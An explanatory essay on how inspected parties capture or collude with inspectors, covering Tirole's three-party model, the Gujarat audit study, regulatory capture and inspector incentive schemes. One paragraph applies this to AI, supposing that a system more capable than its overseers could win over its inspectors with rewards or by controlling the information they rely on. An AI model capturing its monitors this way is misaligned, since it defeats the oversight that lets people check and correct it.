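# Collusion and capture of inspectors: how the inspected party can win over those who monitor it

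## How can an inspector come to serve the party it inspects?

Governments, company owners and treaty bodies often cannot see whether a factory, a manager or a state is keeping to the rules, so they send an inspector and rely on the inspector's report. The inspector may secretly agree with the inspected party to misreport or withhold findings, which is called *collusion*. *Capture* is a wider term that applies whenever an inspector or a whole regulatory agency serves the interests of those it oversees, whether because of payment, career hopes, sympathy or persuasion. Political scientists were already writing about captured agencies in the 1950s. Economists usually start from a 1971 article by George Stigler, and since the mid-1980s many have used a three-party model that goes back to the French economist Jean Tirole.

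In the Indian state of Gujarat, private auditors measured and reported emissions from industrial plants, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the government's limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the true share was 59 percent. The auditors tended to report figures just below the limit.

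### Three parties and a hidden deal

The government in this case is the *principal*, the party that wants the truth and sets the terms for everyone else. The auditor is the *inspector*, and the plant is the *inspected party*. Economists usually call the inspector the "supervisor" and the inspected party the "agent". Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, found the same structure in many places: a defence ministry between the government and a contractor, a foreman between manager and worker, a maître d' between restaurant owner and waiter, and a thesis adviser between the economics profession and a doctoral student.

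An inspector is worth corrupting because the inspected party knows something the principal does not. Suppose a government buys 100 units from a firm whose cost is either 6 or 10 per unit, and cannot tell which. It has to offer 10 to be sure of getting the goods. A firm with a cost of 6 can pose as a high-cost firm and keep 4 on every unit, or 400 in all. This gain is the firm's *information rent*. *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) writes it as Δθ × q, where Δθ is the gap between the two possible unit costs and q is the quantity the government would order from a high-cost firm. The government can shrink the rent by ordering less from firms that say their costs are high, but then it gets fewer goods than it wanted. *Jean Tirole* (2014), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for Tirole's Nobel prize, explains that reimbursing whatever the firm spends would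 remove the rent. But it would also remove the firm's reason to keep costs down.

An inspector who can discover the true cost saves the government 400 and costs the firm the same amount. That 400 is the firm's *stake*, the amount it gains from a false or missing report and so the most it would pay for one. If the inspector draws a flat salary and has no risk of being caught, any payment between 0 and 400 leaves both the inspector and the firm better off than an honest report would. Their secret agreement to trade the report for the payment is a *side contract*. For a plant in Gujarat, the stake would be the cost of cleaner equipment plus any penalty that a truthful reading would bring.

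How far an inspector can distort a report depends on the kind of evidence. *Hard information* is evidence that the principal can check and that the inspector can hide but not forge, such as a sealed instrument record. *Soft information* is a judgement or claim that the principal cannot check, for example that a plant's filters are in good order. The Gujarat readings were soft in practice, even though they were numbers, because an auditor could write down any figure as long as nobody measured the chimneys again. An inspector with hard evidence can at most hide it, but one who reports soft information can also invent an offence as easily as a clean record.

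Tirole used a small example to show how much damage a side contract can do. A production engineer samples the pieces a worker has made and reports how many are faulty; the principal sees only that the pieces have arrived. If all payments among the three are in the open, the principal can pay the engineer a fixed salary, which leaves no reason to lie, and cut the worker's pay when the engineer reports faults. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the two will settle on whichever report brings in the most money between them and split the gain. The engineer's reports then carry no information, and the principal does better not to hire an engineer. Tirole points out that this is an extreme case. If the principal can observe some outcome that tracks the true quality of the work, it can tie the engineer's pay to that outcome and recover part of the loss.

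### Four routes to a favourable report

Tirole models the secret reward as money for simplicity, but expects most such rewards in real organisations to take other forms. He draws on sociologists for evidence. Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting office and the French state tobacco monopoly, found it very hard to get information from foremen about their own workshops because they mostly sided with the employees. A technical engineer likewise protected the privileges of his maintenance workers. Crozier thought that common sense, and even the general interest, often led a controller to falsify information so that the monitored group could reach an acceptable result. Melville Dalton, another sociologist, gives the example of safety inspectors who telephone before a visit, which allows the plant to put things in order. The inspector's only reward is probably an easier working day.

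A favour of this kind, such as a dinner or a job for a nephew, may cost the giver more than it is worth to the recipient, and keeping it secret uses up further resources. This *transfer loss* limits how much of the stake can reach the inspector. Neither side can go to court if the other fails to deliver. Tirole concluded that long relationships help to hold such coalitions together, and that an organisation may have reason to avoid such relationships.

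The most direct way to win over an inspector is immediate payment, which can be legal. In Gujarat, no bribe was needed because the plant paid the auditor's fee, and an auditor known for reporting bad news could expect to lose clients. Agrell and Gautier describe cash bribes as rare in practice and list substitutes such as contracts for firms connected with the regulator's family and private tips about publicly traded assets. Borges, in *Regulation and Regulatory Capture*, adds conference travel and funding for studies that support decisions the industry likes.

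A reward that comes later is harder to prove. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, describe a member of the US Federal Communications Commission who cast a pivotal vote in a series of decisions friendly to industry. Just over a year later, the commissioner left for a vice-presidency at Comcast, a company the commission regulates. They write that this sequence makes capture plausible but far from proven, since a commissioner may vote with an industry out of conviction and receive a job offer for ordinary reasons. Agrell and Gautier call the evidence for this "revolving door" generally weak. The difficulty for the principal is that officials who see which of their predecessors found good jobs can come to expect the same reward without anyone promising it.

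Long contact can produce sympathy without any reward. The best-known document on this is an 1892 letter to a railroad president from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general. Olney advised him not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because the older such a body grew, "the more inclined it will be found to take the business and railroad view". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss object that it proves only what one interested observer expected to happen. There are still reasons to think his expectation sensible, two of which Borges summarises. The public watches a young agency closely but loses interest over time, while the industry keeps up its pressure. Firms also protest loudly when a regulator's mistake hurts them, whereas consumers usually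 fail to notice the mistakes that hurt them, so an official who wants to avoid complaints will gradually come to favour the firm.

The easiest way to persuade a busy inspector is to supply the information the inspector relies on. When the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulated workers' exposure to vinyl chloride in 1974, it relied on an estimate by industry consultants that compliance would cost $1 billion. Agrell and Gautier report that the actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million. OSHA still adopted the rule, so the episode is better evidence that it depended on the industry's figures than that it gave in to the industry's wishes. The obvious cause of this dependence was OSHA's workload. Between 1971 and 2004, the number of people working under its rules rose from 58 million to 115 million, while its staff fell from 2,300 to 2,100.

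Agrell and Gautier model one way a regulator can come to serve the firm it investigates, which they call soft capture. A government pays the regulator an amount m, which exactly covers investigating the firm and estimating its costs. The regulator's estimate is right with probability μ_R, which is above one half. The firm can supply its own estimate for free, but this is right with a lower probability μ_F, perhaps no better than a coin toss. The government can see that a report has arrived but cannot judge its quality. So the regulator passes on the firm's estimate and keeps m, and the firm keeps a larger information rent because the government now knows less. Both gain without any bribe, promise or threat between them, so there is no side contract for an investigator to discover. To get the better estimate, the government has to change the regulator's incentives and raise its expected pay,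 and Agrell and Gautier acknowledge that it may prefer to accept the poorer one.

### When a whole agency changes sides

Economists became interested in the individual inspector fairly recently. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, began with the industry and what it could get from the state. He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. An industry may want four things: a cash subsidy, barriers against new competitors, measures that weaken substitute products or encourage complementary ones, and legally enforced prices. Stigler thought barriers were often more attractive than cash. Quotas on imported oil, for example, cost American consumers $5 billion or more a year. A cash subsidy about half that size would have pleased the industry equally well, but refiners would have had to share it with every newcomer.

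Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler argued that voters put up with such rules because they act through representatives who decide many questions at once, and because a person who loses a little from each rule has no good reason to study any of them.

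Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, although readers now identify him with it. An anniversary essay in ProMarket gives his thesis that industries acquire regulation as its clearest example of overclaiming. Carpenter and Moss criticize Stigler's method, which was to infer the purpose of a law from who gained by it. Any regulation moves money around, so a search for winners will nearly always find some, even where the industry had no hand in the rule.

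Tirole and his colleague Jean-Jacques Laffont instead treat the legislature as a principal that wants regulation to serve the public, the agency as its inspector, and the firm as the inspected party. The agency has the time and expertise to learn whether the firm is efficient, but the legislature has to rely on what the agency reports. The agency and the firm may therefore collude to hide what they know, so that, in the words of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Market power and regulation* (2014), "the authority becomes the firm's advocate". If the legislature knew as much as the agency, the firm would have no rent to protect and no reason to buy the agency's silence. In Stigler's account, an industry can win favorable regulation without this gap in knowledge, because it can bargain directly with politicians.

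The two approaches also differ on where an interest group's power comes from. In the published summary of *The politics of government decision-making*, Laffont and Tirole reject the idea that the group willing to pay the most captures the regulator. Their working paper of the same name (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) ties a group's power to how much the industry knows that Congress does not. They therefore advise a legislature that fears collusion to lower the stakes, for example with contracts that reimburse more of a firm's costs. Such contracts weaken the firm's incentive to economise, but they also leave it a smaller rent, and so less money to pay an inspector. Stigler's followers have more often concluded that the regulation should be abolished.

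Writers still disagree about what counts as capture. Borges, following a 2006 review by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, defines it as the process by which regulated firms influence and manipulate the authorities that are supposed to supervise them. Dal Bó also recognises a broader sense, in which "regulation" covers every form of state intervention and capture could include almost any interest group's hold over the state. Carpenter and Moss are much stricter. They want anyone who alleges capture to state what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively to bring it about. Bribes and job offers can meet this test, but sympathy that develops over years of shared work may not, because nobody set out to create it. Borges nevertheless counts such sympathy as cultural capture, in which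 the regulator comes to think like the firms and sincerely believes that their interests and the public's coincide. Intent is important to a historian assigning blame, but it matters less to a principal, because a report biased by sympathy is as misleading as one the firm has bought, and penalties for taking bribes do nothing to prevent that bias.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new agency and policy, and weak when regulation has lost some of its value but still does more good than harm. They suspect that weak capture is common. Capture is hard to judge from appearances, because in Laffont and Tirole's analysis even a regulator who works under a well-designed framework, takes no bribes and withholds nothing will sometimes look like the firm's advocate.

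The question arises for AI because people may have to check whether a system more capable than they are is keeping to agreed terms. The principal might be a government or the company that runs the system, and the inspectors would be the people who examine its conduct and report on it. The inspectors would be the weak point, because the system might be able to offer them more than any factory owner could, and it might also be the best source of the facts they need to judge it, much as the chemical industry was for OSHA in 1974.

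## What does possible collusion cost when no bribe is paid?

A principal who fears collusion can usually redesign the contracts so that the inspected party has nothing to gain from offering a bribe. The redesigned contracts cost the principal more, even if nobody ever offers the inspector anything. Tirole explained the source of this cost in a 1986 model. He and Laffont later used a version of it to explain why regulation so often relies on weak incentives and rigid rules.

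### Tirole's model

Suppose that a manager runs a plant for its owner. The owner is the principal and the manager is the inspected party. The plant's profit x is the sum of its productivity θ and the manager's effort e:

x = θ + e

Productivity θ is either low or high, and Δθ is the gap. The manager learns θ before deciding how hard to work. The owner sees only x, and so cannot tell a good plant with an idle manager from a poor plant with a hard-working one. Effort e gives the manager disutility g(e), and each extra unit of effort adds more disutility than the one before.

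Say that productivity is either 50 or 70. The owner asks the manager of a poor plant for a profit of 90, which takes an effort of 40, and pays just enough to make up for that effort. The manager of a good plant could pretend that it was a poor one, reach 90 with an effort of only 20, and collect the same pay. To persuade this manager to admit the truth and work properly, the owner has to offer at least as much as the pretence would bring in. That amount is the manager's information rent:

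R = g(e) − g(e − Δθ)

Here e is the effort the owner asks of a manager whose plant is poor. Each unit of effort is harder for the manager than the last, so R, the rent paid at good plants, rises with e. The owner can therefore reduce that rent by asking for less effort at poor plants, but this lowers the profit from them.

Using an inspector is another way to reduce the rent. The inspector sometimes finds proof of the plant's productivity and sometimes finds nothing. With two possible levels of productivity, this gives four situations, which economists call states of nature. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, explains that Tirole treats the proof as hard information, which the inspector can hide but not invent.

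| Productivity | What the inspector finds | Possible reports | Manager's gain from an empty report |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Proof | Proof, or nothing | The rent R |
| High | Nothing | Nothing | None, as no other report is possible |
| Low | Proof | Proof, or nothing | None |
| Low | Nothing | Nothing | None, as no other report is possible |

The owner first offers contracts that fix the inspector's pay S and the manager's wage W for every combination of profit and report. The inspector and manager both accept before they know how productive the plant is. After signing, they can make a side contract that the owner cannot see. Tirole assumes ideal conditions for this side contract, in which both sides keep to it, no money is lost in the transfer, and the manager knows exactly what evidence the inspector holds.

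Since the inspector and the manager can split any gain between them, they will act like a single person and choose whatever brings in the most for the two together. Their joint payoff is J = S + W − g(e). If the owner wants honest reports, the contracts have to satisfy three conditions, known as coalition constraints:

- J(high, proof) ≥ J(high, no proof). The pair must not gain by hiding proof that the plant is good.
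- J(low, proof) ≥ J(low, no proof). The pair must not gain by hiding proof that the plant is poor.
- J(high, no proof) ≥ J(low, no proof) + R. If there is no proof and the plant is good, the pair must not gain by passing it off as poor.

Only the condition that deters hiding proof of high productivity costs the owner anything extra. Proof of low productivity helps the manager, because it confirms that a modest profit was the best possible, so nobody will pay to suppress it. When there is no proof, the inspector has no choice about what to report. The owner already pays the manager R to admit that productivity is high, so the manager and inspector cannot gain by lying about it either, as long as the inspector's pay does not depend on what the manager admits.

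Proof of high productivity is different because it would let the owner stop paying the rent. The manager would give up to R to keep it hidden. To avoid paying the manager any rent once the proof is reported, the owner has to pay the inspector at least R more for the proof than for an empty report.

An inspector on a flat salary therefore behaves like the manager's advocate. The inspector will report all evidence that excuses a low profit, but will tend to hide evidence that the manager could have done better. This can happen even if the inspector doesn't particularly like the manager, because the manager is the only one of the three with a reason to pay for silence.

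### Why the best contract leaves no room for a bribe

Tirole showed that the principal cannot do better by saving the reward and tolerating some bribery. Whatever the principal can achieve with a contract that leads to bribes, it can also achieve with a collusion-proof contract, under which the inspector and the inspected party have nothing to gain from a side deal. This result is known as the equivalence principle, and it means that the principal needs to consider only collusion-proof contracts when looking for the best one.

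Suppose the owner pays the manager a rent of 100, and the manager hands all of it to the inspector in exchange for hiding the proof. Because of the transfer loss, the inspector values this bribe at only 80. If the owner instead stops paying the rent and pays the inspector 80 directly for the proof, the inspector is as well off as before, and so is the manager, who was giving the rent away. The owner saves the 20 that was lost in the transfer.

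The argument still works if the manager keeps part of the rent. Suppose the manager pays a bribe of 50, which the inspector values at 40, and keeps the other 50. The owner can copy this outcome by paying the inspector 40 for the proof and letting the manager keep 50, at a total cost of 90.

*The politics of government decision-making* contains a full proof for the case of a regulated firm. Laffont and Tirole first list a few conditions that any outcome must meet under any contract. One is that a firm and an agency with hard evidence must be at least as well off together when they reveal it as when they hide it, since they can always act as if they had none. Laffont and Tirole then find the best outcome for the principal under these conditions, which involves no bribes, and construct a contract that achieves it. They also show that the principal could not do better with a more elaborate scheme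 in which the firm and the agency each made further announcements.

The possibility of collusion can therefore do harm even when nobody pays a bribe. An organisation with the best possible contracts would have no bribes at all, but its accounts would show the cost as generous pay for inspectors and low output from poor plants. Laffont and Tirole suggest that actual collusion is probably only the "tip of the iceberg", and that the larger part is the rules and policies that exist to prevent it.

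The same requirement may arise in chains of monitors. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) models a principal who starts with the agent who is easiest to monitor, then relies on that agent to monitor the next, and so on. The model excludes collusion, but the paper discusses what would change if it were possible. If the agents could talk but not pay one another, the principal might need only a small change to the contracts, such as a penalty for evaluations that match the evaluated agent's own information too closely. If they could also pay one another, those higher up the chain might need incentives strong enough to outweigh the largest bribe that anyone below could offer.

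### What an honest report costs

The cost depends on three things: the rent, the chance that the inspector finds proof, and how much of a bribe's value reaches the inspector. Suppose that the plant is a good one, that the rent is 100, that the inspector finds proof with probability 0.6, and that a bribe of 100 is worth 80 to the inspector. Leaving aside the inspector's basic salary, the owner can expect the following costs:

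- With no inspector, the owner always pays the rent, which costs 100.
- With an inspector who would never take a bribe, the owner pays the rent only when there is no proof. The expected cost is 0.4 × 100 = 40.
- With an inspector who would take one, the owner also has to pay 80 whenever the inspector produces proof. The expected cost is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 100 = 88.

An honest inspector saves the owner 60, but a corruptible one saves only 12, although both report truthfully and neither receives a bribe. The difference of 48 is the corruptible inspector's expected reward.

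The 12 is the probability of finding proof multiplied by the part of the bribe lost in transfer, 0.6 × 20. Everything the owner saves in this example comes from that loss. If bribes lost no value in transfer, the owner would have to pay 100 for each proof and might as well not hire an inspector. If the inspector found proof every time, the cost would fall from 40 to 0 with an honest inspector, but only from 88 to 80 with a corruptible one. The owner would gain more by making bribes harder to enjoy. If a bribe of 100 were worth only 50 to the inspector, the cost would drop from 88 to 70.

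In principle, the owner can recover the missing 48 by charging the inspector for the job in advance. If half of all plants are good, the inspector can expect to earn 0.5 × 48 = 24 in rewards at an average plant, so the owner can charge 24 or deduct it from the salary. In 30 percent of cases the inspector finds proof of high productivity, receives 80 and comes out 56 ahead, while in the other 70 percent the inspector loses 24. These gains and losses cancel out on average, so an inspector who does not mind risk will accept. The owner's average cost per plant falls from 44 to 20, the same as with an honest inspector.

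In one of the two limiting cases of Tirole's model, the inspector is risk-neutral, caring only about average income, and the possibility of collusion costs the owner nothing. Mookherjee describes the solution as selling the firm to the inspector. An inspector who has bought the right to the profits has no reason to help the manager hide how high they could be.

Most people could not buy the firm they inspect, and many could not afford to go unpaid for months because their reports contained no proof. The law may also forbid an employer to pay so little. Economists call such a floor on pay *limited liability*. Under it, the owner still has to add 80 when the inspector brings proof, but can no longer deduct 24 when the inspector brings none. Laffont and Tirole's regulatory agency has a similar protection, because it already knows what evidence it holds when the legislature offers the contract.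 An agency that knew it had no proof would refuse to pay for the chance of a reward.

Risk aversion causes the same difficulty even for an inspector who could afford the fee. An inspector who faces a 70 percent chance of losing 24 will want extra pay for bearing that risk. For small risks, this extra pay grows roughly with the square of the amount at stake, so halving the reward cuts the extra pay to about a quarter.

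The opposite extreme is an infinitely risk-averse inspector, who judges a contract only by its worst outcome and so would not accept even a slightly lower salary in return for a chance of a large reward. In Tirole's original model bribes lose none of their value, so a reward big enough to make the inspector report the evidence against the manager would cost as much as the rent it saved. The owner does better to leave the evidence unused and let the manager keep the rent, because the manager puts some value on the prospect of receiving it and will accept less pay in other situations.

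Mookherjee points out that even this inspector can be worth hiring if the salary is low enough. The inspector will still provide proof when a plant is poor. The manager of a good plant cannot produce that proof, so the owner can ask for full effort from a manager who has the proof without raising anyone's rent.

Most inspectors fall between the two limits, so the owner may want to split the rent. In the example with limited liability, the owner could let the manager keep 30 even after the inspector has proved that the plant is good. The manager would then gain only 70 from hiding the evidence, so the inspector's reward could fall from 80 to 56. The total payment rises from 80 to 86, but the inspector's income varies less. Laffont and Tirole note that this can be worthwhile when the inspector fears risk much more than the manager does. The inspector then becomes in effect the manager's advocate,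 because the manager keeps part of the rent even though the inspector has told the truth.

So far the manager has waited to see what the inspector found, but a manager might instead pay the inspector not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this possibility and a cost of inspection to Tirole's model. They find that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion when inspection is cheap and likely to produce information. Otherwise the principal has to widen the gap between the inspector's pay for proof and for an empty report.

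In the running example, the manager of a good plant raises the expected rent from 40 to 100 by preventing the inspection, and an advance bribe of that extra 60 is worth 48 to the inspector. A reward of 80 with a 0.6 chance of success is also worth 48, so the two offers match if inspecting costs the inspector nothing. If it costs the inspector 10, the reward has to rise to about 97. The owner's expected cost then reaches 98, which leaves hardly any reason to hire the inspector.

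### Lower stakes

So far the rent has been fixed at 100, but the owner can change it, and Laffont and Tirole's advice to lower the stakes follows from this. In their model of regulation, where Congress is the principal, a firm's costs depend on its technology and on how hard its managers work to save money. A firm with good technology earns a larger rent when Congress expects more cost-cutting from firms with poor technology.

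If Φ is the rent and λ is the extra cost of getting one dollar's worth of benefit to the agency, Congress has to pay the agency at least Φ / (1 + λ) for proof that the firm is efficient. With a rent of 100 and a λ of 0.25, this minimum is 80, as in the earlier example. The agency's reward therefore rises and falls with the rent.

With an honest inspector, a unit of rent costs the principal 0.4 on average, because the principal pays it only when there is no proof. With a corruptible inspector, it costs 0.88, because it also raises the reward for proof. The principal will therefore want to cut the rent further, even though weaker incentives lead high-cost firms to make less effort to save money.

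Suppose that cutting the rent by y costs the principal y²/100 in lost effort, so each further unit cut costs more than the last. The best cut is then 50 times the average cost of a unit of rent.

| | No inspector | Honest inspector | Corruptible inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost if the rent stays at 100 | 100 | 40 | 88 |
| Best cut in the rent | 50 | 20 | 44 |
| Rent that remains | 50 | 80 | 56 |
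| Loss from weaker effort | 25 | 4 | 19 |
| Total cost after the cut | 75 | 36 | 69 |

With a corruptible inspector, the principal more than doubles the cut and accepts nearly five times as much lost effort. The reward for proof falls from 80 to about 45. Lower stakes reduce the total cost from 88 to 69, still far above the 36 possible with an honest inspector.

The firm would be better off if everybody knew that it could not pay a bribe. In the example, its expected rent is 32 when the inspector is honest (0.4 × 80) but about 22 when the inspector is corruptible (0.4 × 56). Laffont and Tirole conclude more generally that an interest group may be hurt by its own power. The inspector gains, with an expected reward of about 27. Mookherjee thinks that collusion probably helps to explain why middle managers earn large rents and why large organisations tend to be less productive, but says economists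 still lack a workable model that derives the size of firms from collusion.

In Laffont and Tirole's model, possible collusion leads Congress to weaken cost-cutting incentives only for a firm that claims to have high costs when the agency has found no evidence. In that case, consumers pay a higher price and the firm produces less. Incentives stay at full strength for the efficient firm, and for a high-cost firm if the agency has proved that its costs are high.

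### Less discretion

Groups other than the regulated firm may also want to influence the agency. Laffont and Tirole consider a plant whose pollution rises with its output, and local residents who suffer from the pollution but do not buy the product. If the agency proves that the plant's technology is poor, Congress no longer has to worry about overpaying an efficient firm that claims to have high costs, so it can give the plant strong incentives, and output rises. If the agency reports nothing, Congress keeps incentives weak and output stays lower. The residents therefore have a reason to pay the agency to hide proof that the plant's costs are high, even though the firm itself would not mind revealing it.

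Congress responds by making its decision depend less on the agency's report. It lowers output when there is proof and raises it when there is none, in some cases until the two levels are the same. Laffont and Tirole measure an agency's discretion by how strongly decisions respond to its reports, so by their measure the agency loses some or all of it. But a higher output without proof requires stronger incentives, which increase the firm's rent, so the firm earns more when the residents are better organised. Laffont and Tirole call the firm and the residents "objective accomplices" because both gain from keeping Congress ignorant, even if they disagree about everything else.

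This example explains why they think a group has more power when it gains from inefficient regulation, by which they mean regulation that suffers from a lack of information. The only improper thing the agency can do with hard evidence is hide it, so a group that wants evidence hidden has a reason to pay the agency. Customers who want a large output at a low price need Congress to know the truth, but the agency already has a reason to report it, so paying the agency would not change what it does.

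A group's influence over the agency can depend on what the group wants. Residents who want the plant to produce less gain from Congress's ignorance. If they want it to install cleaner equipment instead, they lose their influence, because they need Congress to know how cheaply the plant can do so. Laffont and Tirole apply the same reasoning to welfare payments financed by taxes on the rich. Bad regulation keeps the payments low, so the rich have more to gain from influencing the agency than the poor do.

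Some of these results assume that Congress cannot do without the firm. If it can, it may deal only with efficient firms and close the rest. An efficient firm then gains nothing by posing as a high-cost one, because it would be shut down. A stronger environmental lobby can push Congress towards this policy, which removes the efficient firm's rent that the lobby would otherwise have increased.

Laffont and Tirole's most rigid rule comes from an example in which a firm serves two groups of customers, one slightly cheaper to serve than the other, and only the firm and the customers know which. Without collusion, Congress would set a lower price for the cheaper group. But the more expensive group can pay the firm to misreport which group is which. The customers' gain from this lie grows with the gap between the two prices. The firm's cost of lying grows with the same gap multiplied by the difference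 in the cost of serving the groups, which makes it much smaller than the gain if the costs are nearly equal. Narrowing the price gap therefore does not prevent the lie, because the firm's cost shrinks along with the customers' gain. When the costs are close enough, the best policy is to charge everybody the same price, even though everybody knows that the costs differ. Congress lets prices differ only when the cost gap is large enough to make lying expensive for the firm.

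The danger of collusion can explain all these arrangements, which would otherwise probably look like bad management. The government reimburses costs that a firm could have avoided, charges the same price to customers who cost different amounts to serve, and partly ignores the reports of experts it employs. The model predicts such bureaucratic rules because nobody will pay to influence a report that has no effect on the decision. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences therefore warns that weak incentives are not necessarily a sign of poor design.

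The Academy describes another reason for weak incentives, which has nothing to do with inspectors. If customers cannot judge a product's quality before they buy it, a firm under strong pressure to cut costs may make the product worse. A cost-reimbursement contract is therefore not proof of a sensible defence against collusion, because an economist cannot tell from the contract alone whether the government had collusion in mind, or quality, or neither. The Academy also cites a study of French public transport by Gagnepain and Ivaldi, who estimated that existing policies were far from the best available and that contracts reimbursing all costs reduced social welfare because operators made too little effort to save.

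The advice to lower the stakes depends on a link between strong incentives and large rents, which has better support. According to studies the Academy summarises, telephone companies under price caps, which let a firm keep what it saves, charged lower rates on average and reported higher profits than companies whose prices followed their costs. The Academy notes that the comparison is imperfect. Efficient firms have more to gain from a price cap and may be more likely to end up with one, so some of the extra profit could reflect the kind of firm rather than the contract.

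### Why do bribes still happen?

Favours do change hands in practice. Laffont and Tirole cite a US Defense Department directive that allowed gratuities as part of a "customary exchange of social amenities" between friends and relatives, and they count 820 committees, mostly closed to the public, where defence officials met industry representatives in 1979. These facts need explaining if the best contract removes every reason for a side deal.

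The equivalence principle identifies which contract a principal should choose, but a real government may not have chosen it. In Gujarat, plants paid their own auditors, an arrangement about as far from collusion-proof as possible. Many governments are required by law to pay officials fixed salaries, so they could not offer a bonus equal to four-fifths of a company's stake. Others may not know how large the stake is.

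The principle can also fail when the principal has full freedom over the contract, because it requires the principal to be able to replace any bribe at no greater cost. Laffont and Tirole point out that this may not hold for an outside group that pays none of the taxes that fund the agency's reward. If such a group can pass money to the agency more cheaply than the government can raise it through taxation, the government may do better to let the group pay. They thought this unlikely in developed economies, where they put the cost of raising a dollar in taxes at about 30 cents on top of the dollar itself. A country with a weak tax system and well-organised lobbies might be different.

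The principal also has to know what kind of inspector it employs. If some inspectors are honest and others are not, a reward large enough to keep the most corruptible honest may cost more than an occasional bribe, so in some later models it is better to tolerate bribery. The evidence must be hard too. Laffont and Tirole found that when the colluding parties share soft information, letting one group of customers pay the firm to tell the truth can usefully offset another group that would pay it to lie.

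Laffont and Tirole also assume that Congress wants the truth and acts for the public. They call this "clearly an oversimplification", because members of Congress depend on interest groups too. One of their defences is that the "agency" in the model could stand for both the agency and the congressional committee that oversees it, and "Congress" for everyone else. This helps when the industry has won over only the committee, but if it had captured the whole legislature, the legislature would have no interest in paying for evidence against the industry.

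All these failures make bribes more likely than the model predicts, but another of Tirole's assumptions overstates the risk. He assumes that the inspector and the inspected party can rely on their side contract as if a court would enforce it, although in reality either may break it. If they distrust each other, a reward well below 80 may be enough to obtain the proof, and an owner who pays the full amount is partly paying to prevent deals that would have failed anyway.

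## How should inspectors be rewarded and punished?

The principal can make honesty more profitable by rewarding the inspector for proof, offering a job too good to lose, or fining an inspector who takes a bribe. Suppose the inspector has proof of a violation and could get a bribe worth b for hiding it. The principal discovers a bribe with probability p. B is the bounty for each violation the inspector proves, L is how much more the job is worth than the inspector's next best one, and F is the fine for a proven bribe. The table shows when the inspector gains more by refusing a bribe worth 80 if the principal discovers one bribe in ten.

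| Scheme | Refusing pays when | Smallest amount that works |
|---|---|---|
| High wage, lost on dismissal | p × L ≥ b | A job worth 800 more than the alternative |
| Fine for a proven bribe | p × F ≥ b | A fine of 800 |
| Bounty for each proven violation | B ≥ b | A bounty of 80 |

If the principal combines all three, the condition is B + p(L + F) ≥ b. A bounty of 30, a job worth 300 more than the alternative and a fine of 200 would just meet it.

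The principal has to pay the bounty every time an inspector brings proof, so it may not be the cheapest option even though it looks that way. A fine costs the principal little, but few inspectors could pay ten times the value of a bribe. Unlike the bounty, the fine and the good job work only if the principal sometimes discovers bribes.

### A job worth keeping

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed two ways to keep law enforcers honest. One is to monitor them and pay them enough to make honesty attractive. The other is to make them partners of the victims in claiming compensation, which works much like a bounty.

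The government does not have to pay the high wage every year. Suppose an official serves for two years and can expect one bribe offer of 80 each year. In the second year, the official has no later income to lose, so the wage has to be 800 above what other jobs pay. In the first year, an ordinary wage is enough, because an official dismissed that year loses the extra 800 due in the second. The extra pay works like a pension. *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct* (Johnsen and Marcus, 2020) applies the same theory to American police officers, who could lose their pensions for misconduct.

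The government can recover the 800 by charging recruits an entrance fee, if they can afford it. A high wage also gives inspectors no reason to look for violations, since they earn the same whether they find ten or none.

### When heavier penalties backfire

Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, study an inspector who has to make an effort to monitor a factory's pollution and may then take a bribe. They find that a higher penalty for corruption may increase pollution, because the prospect of a bribe can be what makes the inspector work.

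Suppose an inspector can see that a factory is polluting but has to search for proof. A thorough search costs the inspector 45 and succeeds 90 percent of the time, while a casual one costs nothing and succeeds 40 percent of the time. An inspector who finds proof can either have the factory fined 200 or take a bribe and face an expected penalty of 10. The bribe saves the two of them 190 in total. If they split this equally, the factory pays a bribe of 105 and the inspector gains 95 after the expected penalty.

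If the government raises the expected penalty to 40, the inspector will demand a bribe of 120 to compensate for the extra risk. After subtracting that penalty, the inspector's gain falls to 80, and a thorough search is no longer worth the effort. A factory that could stop polluting at a cost of 70 would have done so before the change, but would now rather pollute.

| Expected penalty for taking a bribe | Bribe | Inspector's gain from proof | Search | Factory's expected cost of polluting |
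|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 105 | 95 | Thorough | 94.5 |
| 40 | 120 | 80 | Casual | 48 |
| More than 200 | None | None | Casual | 80 |
| 10, plus a bounty of 200 | None | 200 | Thorough | 180 |

A penalty ends the bribe only when it exceeds everything the factory could save. A smaller penalty makes the bribe larger. A bounty of 200, which the government can pay out of the factory's fine, ends the bribe and keeps the inspector working. Mookherjee and Png conclude that bribery is an inefficient way to encourage inspectors to monitor and that society should eliminate it.

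Polinsky and Shavell, in *Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement*, are more favourable to penalties that fall short of this. A bribe weakens deterrence because it is smaller than the fine it replaces, and the state may not be able to make up for this by raising the fine. They argue that penalising bribery can be worthwhile even if bribes continue, because the offender then faces both the bribe and the risk of a further sanction. In the example, the factory pays more for each bribe after the penalty goes up, and the benefit disappears only because the inspector finds proof less often. The case for a moderate penalty is therefore stronger where inspectors can find violations with little effort.

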